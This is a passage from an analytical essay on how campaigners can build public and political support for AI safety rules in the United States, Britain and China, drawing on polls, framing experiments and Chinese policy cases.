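| Age limits on chatbots | No effect | Helps | No effect |
| Making companies liable for harm | Little effect | Helps | Helps somewhat, though no company could pay for a catastrophe |
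| Independent testing before release | Little effect | Helps | Helps, if testers look for it |
| Limits on the pace of development | Helps by allowing time to adjust | Helps somewhat | Helps |

Jobs are the most popular theme but a poor way to build support for safety testing, because a model can pass every test and still replace accountants. In China, public anger about driverless taxis contributed to rules on dismissals, retraining and employment risk, none of which involves checking whether a system might escape human control. Trippenbach and colleagues also heard in focus groups that people who fear for their jobs rarely see this as a political matter, and many think it's up to them to retrain.

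Concern for children is a better way to build support for broader safety measures. After the suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots, the obvious demands were testing before release, outside audits and legal liability, which can also cover more dangerous systems. Concern about weapons may also help. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in the American test and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest respondents, who are among the harder groups for safety campaigners to reach. Brian O'Neill, a computing professor who commented on the Quinnipiac poll, noted that Americans worry much more about people using AI to hurt others than about AI itself threatening humanity. A law requiring companies to test whether a model helps someone make a bioweapon creates a body of testers who could later test for other dangers.

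Campaigners can still warn about losing control of AI. Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of extinction did not make people less concerned about present harms. A campaigner who opens with the risks chatbots pose to children can add that the same tests should check whether systems resist being switched off. Listeners then know what the campaigner wants, and the tests are more likely to cover that danger.

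### Answering the race argument

Americans who want AI to slow down soon hear that China won't. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 in which between 55% and 77% of respondents said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down. Donald Trump rejected a slowdown in September and framed AI as a race, telling reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins".

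Many American voters seem willing to risk losing the lead in AI for the sake of safety. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* describes an April 2026 survey of 2,702 registered voters by the polling company Change Research. A majority preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Republicans were less supportive than others, but more of them supported regulation on these terms than opposed it. A March 2025 survey by the same company had a similar result, and also found majorities in favour of keeping the lead and slowing China down.

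People can hold both views because they rarely have to choose between them. The April question made respondents choose but didn't present either side's arguments. In a real campaign, opponents would bring up Chinese AI weapons, and safety measures would probably lose some support. Still, the administration's argument starts with less public support than the administration's confidence suggests. Ortutay and Sanders report that about eight in ten Americans think it extremely or very important that the government keep AI under human control, while slightly under half say the same about competing with China.

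Campaigners could answer the race argument in at least three ways. They could accept that rules may cause the country to lose its lead and say that safety is worth it, the position Change Research tested. They could say that rules help a country win because safe AI is a better product, but this teaches people that winning is what matters, so people may choose speed the next time it conflicts with safety. Or they could propose limits that bind China too.

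The proposal to bind China addresses the central argument, but American voters divide over international cooperation. In the Fox News poll, 51% wanted the United States to coordinate AI regulation with other countries and 49% wanted it to act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence. The two parties were only six points apart on putting the public interest before innovation. Domestic safety rules therefore look easier to pass with votes from both parties than a treaty does. These polls did not include a question about an agreement with inspections to catch cheating, which might appeal to people who distrust China. That question would be worth testing before campaigners conclude that Republicans oppose treaties in general.

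Using the race frame for other purposes is risky. Diffusion randomly gave each British respondent one of three versions of a question about how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI.

| Version of the question | Extremely or very important, % | Not very important at all, % |
|---|---|---|
| No rival mentioned | 53 | 7 |
| Instead of relying on the United States | 63 | 5 |
| Before China does | 55 | 10 |

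Mentioning dependence on America raised support for building AI by ten points, while mentioning China made some people keener and others more dismissive. Diffusion reports that the China version lowered support among Green voters by eight points. But the Greens won about 6% of the vote in 2024, so each version probably reached only about 55 of their voters, and the drop could easily be chance. The question didn't measure support for safety rules, so a campaign that used foreign rivals to rouse the public could end up with more data centres and no new safety rules.

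### Speakers and party badges

In early 2026, 65% of American adults thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% thought it had done too much. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that majorities of Democrats (77%), independents (72%) and Republicans (53%) held the first view, although the Republicans' own party ran the government. Even among the few people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very positive, 43% thought the government had done too little.

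The centre calls AI regulation the least polarised of eight issues in its survey of 1,330 people. Asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73% of Democrats and 8% of Republicans said yes. This 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight, compared with 75 points on immigration and 76 on inflation, but it is still large. The parties were only 24 points apart on whether the government had done too little. The two questions measure different things, but the contrast suggests that people can quickly divide along party lines once a politician's name is attached to an issue. The gap between the parties that opened up during 2026 fits this pattern.

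Zaller's account of elite cues explains why a famous ally can hurt a cause. If a Democratic leader makes AI safety a signature issue, Democrats may support it more strongly while Republicans come to see it as a Democratic cause. Campaigners who want laws that outlast one administration would do better to recruit speakers from both parties early. The Republican lawmakers who broke with their own president in September by taking the risk of catastrophe seriously are probably more useful than another Democrat would be.

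There is little evidence about other kinds of speaker. Naming the source made little difference in the experiments on foreign aid and on AI's energy use. Party may therefore matter much more than expertise, but none of these experiments compared a Republican and a Democrat making the same case for AI safety.

Governments are weak messengers in both countries. Stanford HAI found that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. In the British study, 85% wanted stronger laws, but only 18% had any trust in the government's ability to control AI. Independent regulators had a net favourability of +26, compared with −8 for the government's own AI Security Institute. Some of that difference may come from comparing a real organisation with an ideal one that doesn't exist yet.

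Wording can also make a message seem to belong to one party. Diffusion's message about workers opened with a patriotic tribute to British labour, which scored well with the most anxious and distrustful voters but annoyed many professionals in focus groups. One council officer in Birmingham objected that the message was written about people like her instead of for them. An employment lawyer suggested keeping the demand but replacing the opening with a list of real workplaces, such as call centres, hospitals and classrooms. That seems like good advice for any message that has to reach voters on both sides.

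Campaigns for safety measures should make demands moderate enough for people who are hopeful about AI to accept. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they are optimistic about its scientific benefits. In Britain, one of the groups that supports regulation is also excited about AI, and Diffusion expects that group to leave a campaign that sounds like "stop AI". Some people who fear extinction think stopping AI is the only adequate response. They have reason to say so, but they should expect a smaller coalition if they campaign for it.

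### Why 80% can be weak pressure

A politician who ignores 80% of voters seems to be taking a great risk, yet politicians do it often. What matters is how many people would change their vote:

votes at stake = people who hold the view × share who know the politician's position × share who would vote on it

In a hypothetical district, 80,000 voters want safety standards for AI companies, and 8,000 think the standards threaten their work or investments. If 20% of the supporters know how their representative voted and 5% of those care enough to switch, voting against the standards loses the representative 800 votes. If 50% of the opponents know and 40% of those would switch, voting for the standards loses 1,600. The representative therefore loses fewer votes by opposing the standards, even though ten times as many voters want them. Campaign donations from the industry make the imbalance worse.

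On AI safety, voters see little difference between the parties and give the issue low priority. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans think either party handles AI better, so most voters who care about the issue don't know which party to reward. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in which people ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Worry has grown since then. By June 2026, just over a third of Public First's respondents put AI among their top concerns for the next five years, but people can have several top concerns, so AI may not decide how they vote.

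Ballot measures remove both obstacles, because people voting on a data centre know exactly what they are voting on. In November 2026, Americans rejected data centres in 40 of 41 such measures. Campaigners can get some of the same effect by securing recorded votes on a specific bill and publishing who supported it. They can also tie AI to problems that already decide elections. In Britain, Diffusion found that voters leaving the Labour Party were markedly more worried about AI than those staying, though this doesn't show that AI made anyone leave.

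Policy may also fall short of public support for safety because officials and legislators underestimate that support. In the conjoint experiment, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs also preferred safety to innovation, but by 8.5 points less than people with none of these advantages. Officials and legislators mostly come from the first group, so the people they know tend to care less about safety than the rest of the public does.

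### How worry reaches policy in China

Chinese officials don't face competitive elections, but they worry about unrest and about the Party's claim to make people better off, which scholars call *performance legitimacy*. Scanlon (2026) argues in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* that these worries make the government surprisingly responsive to complaints about jobs.

Public worries about AI have fairly clear routes to China's leaders. Workers petition local governments or protest, and local officials have to keep order. Censors and internet monitors report what people are angry about online. Courts and labour bureaus settle disputes, and their decisions can spread. After an employer replaced a worker named Liu with an automated system, for example, Beijing's labour bureau published his case as a model for similar disputes. Experts and company founders who advise the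 leadership also pass on worries. In February 2026 the economist Cai Fang argued that AI would increasingly replace human jobs and that China should consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

There are still reasons to doubt that public opinion constrains Beijing. The State Council has kept its target of 90% AI adoption by 2030, and the October 2026 guidelines on employment strongly favour spreading the technology. Censors can remove a complaint more easily than officials can resolve it, and because enforcement is weak, one worker's court victory may not help others. Some of the evidence that the government responds to the public is also weaker than it looks. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States, but an official can answer a query without changing anything.

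But officials have also restricted what companies could do. After the Wuhan dispute over driverless taxis, the authorities spent several months refusing to approve new vehicles for Baidu's service or let it expand to other cities. An industry representative told Scanlon that the delivery company Meituan had limited its use of driverless vehicles because of government pressure to protect its couriers. The Wuhan freeze is firmer evidence than this one person's account, and it held back a national champion in an industry the government wanted to grow.

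Public feeling seems able to change the pace of AI adoption and who pays for it, but not the goal of spreading AI. It has the most effect when a group that could cause trouble complains about livelihoods and blames a company.

Worry about losing control of AI has none of these features. A taxi driver can show the mayor's office a falling income, and monthly statistics track youth unemployment, which stood at 16.9% in March 2026. But nobody has lost a livelihood to a superintelligent system, and no mayor is responsible for preventing one. The worry may also be rare in China, where only 17% of the Peking and Tsinghua students surveyed in 2024 agreed that AI might threaten humanity's existence.

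The national safety framework nevertheless makes preventing loss of control a governing principle. That commitment probably came more from technical experts and the leadership's fears than from public pressure. Leaders have a selfish reason to care, since an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control.

For people who want stronger safety measures in China, this suggests working mainly through scientists, standards committees and the officials who listen to them. The safety framework has no legal force, so a researcher can propose binding tests for the dangers it already lists without contradicting the official account. That is much safer than accusing the state. Public support would still help if an accident made the danger visible, because officials would then need a policy quickly and would probably adopt one that experts had prepared.

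The Chinese public's preference for national rules is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than the same preference would be in a democracy. If the leadership signed a treaty, state media would present it as proof that China acts responsibly in the world, and few people would hear an argument against it. The harder task is to persuade the leadership that other countries would comply.

### Is choosing a frame manipulation?

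Some people will feel uneasy when campaigners test 18 messages and use the one that scores highest, because the campaigners seem to be choosing words for their effect, whether or not they give the best reasons. A campaigner who fears extinction but talks about jobs because that message tests better may win support from people who don't know what they are supporting.

A speech about AI has to begin with hospitals, layoffs or something else, so framing in general can't be wrong. This is a common defence of framing, but it doesn't excuse a campaigner who chooses a misleading frame, just as having to choose words doesn't excuse a lie.

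A better test is whether supporters would feel cheated if they learned why the campaigner chose the message. Parents who back safety testing because chatbots harmed teenagers would probably not mind that the campaigner also fears losing control of AI, since the testing does protect their children. Workers who join a campaign to protect their jobs could fairly complain if it used its influence to win tests that save no jobs. Using fears about jobs to build support for safety testing is therefore an ethical problem as well as a practical one.

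Diffusion's advice is harder to defend on this test. It recommends a structure of "values, villain, vision", with American technology billionaires as the villain, and suggests naming the villain only when campaigners need to mobilise people. It is fair to hold companies responsible for what they decide to release, but the suggested wording says that a handful of billionaires are benefiting themselves at everyone else's expense while nobody stops them. That claim is too sweeping, because some AI executives have paid for campaigns in favour of stronger safeguards. A campaigner who uses it because it scores well is doing what safety advocates accuse the industry of doing.

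Testing can also encourage honest messages if it measures what people think after reflection. A message that loses its initial support once people think about it probably relies on a weak argument. The growth message followed that pattern with several groups in Britain, while the warning about runaway AI gained support as people thought about it. People can still believe a false claim after careful thought. But choosing messages by how people rate them after reflection and after hearing the best reply would reward better arguments than choosing them by immediate reactions.

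Selective framing is also less harmful in an open society than under a state that censors, because critics can reply. When American campaigners omit the benefits of AI, the companies will quickly supply them, while a Chinese viewer who hears only that the government is managing AI's risks may never learn what a critic would have said. This doesn't excuse deception. Trippenbach and colleagues published their plan to start with everyday harms and move towards catastrophic ones, so anyone can read what their campaign is for.
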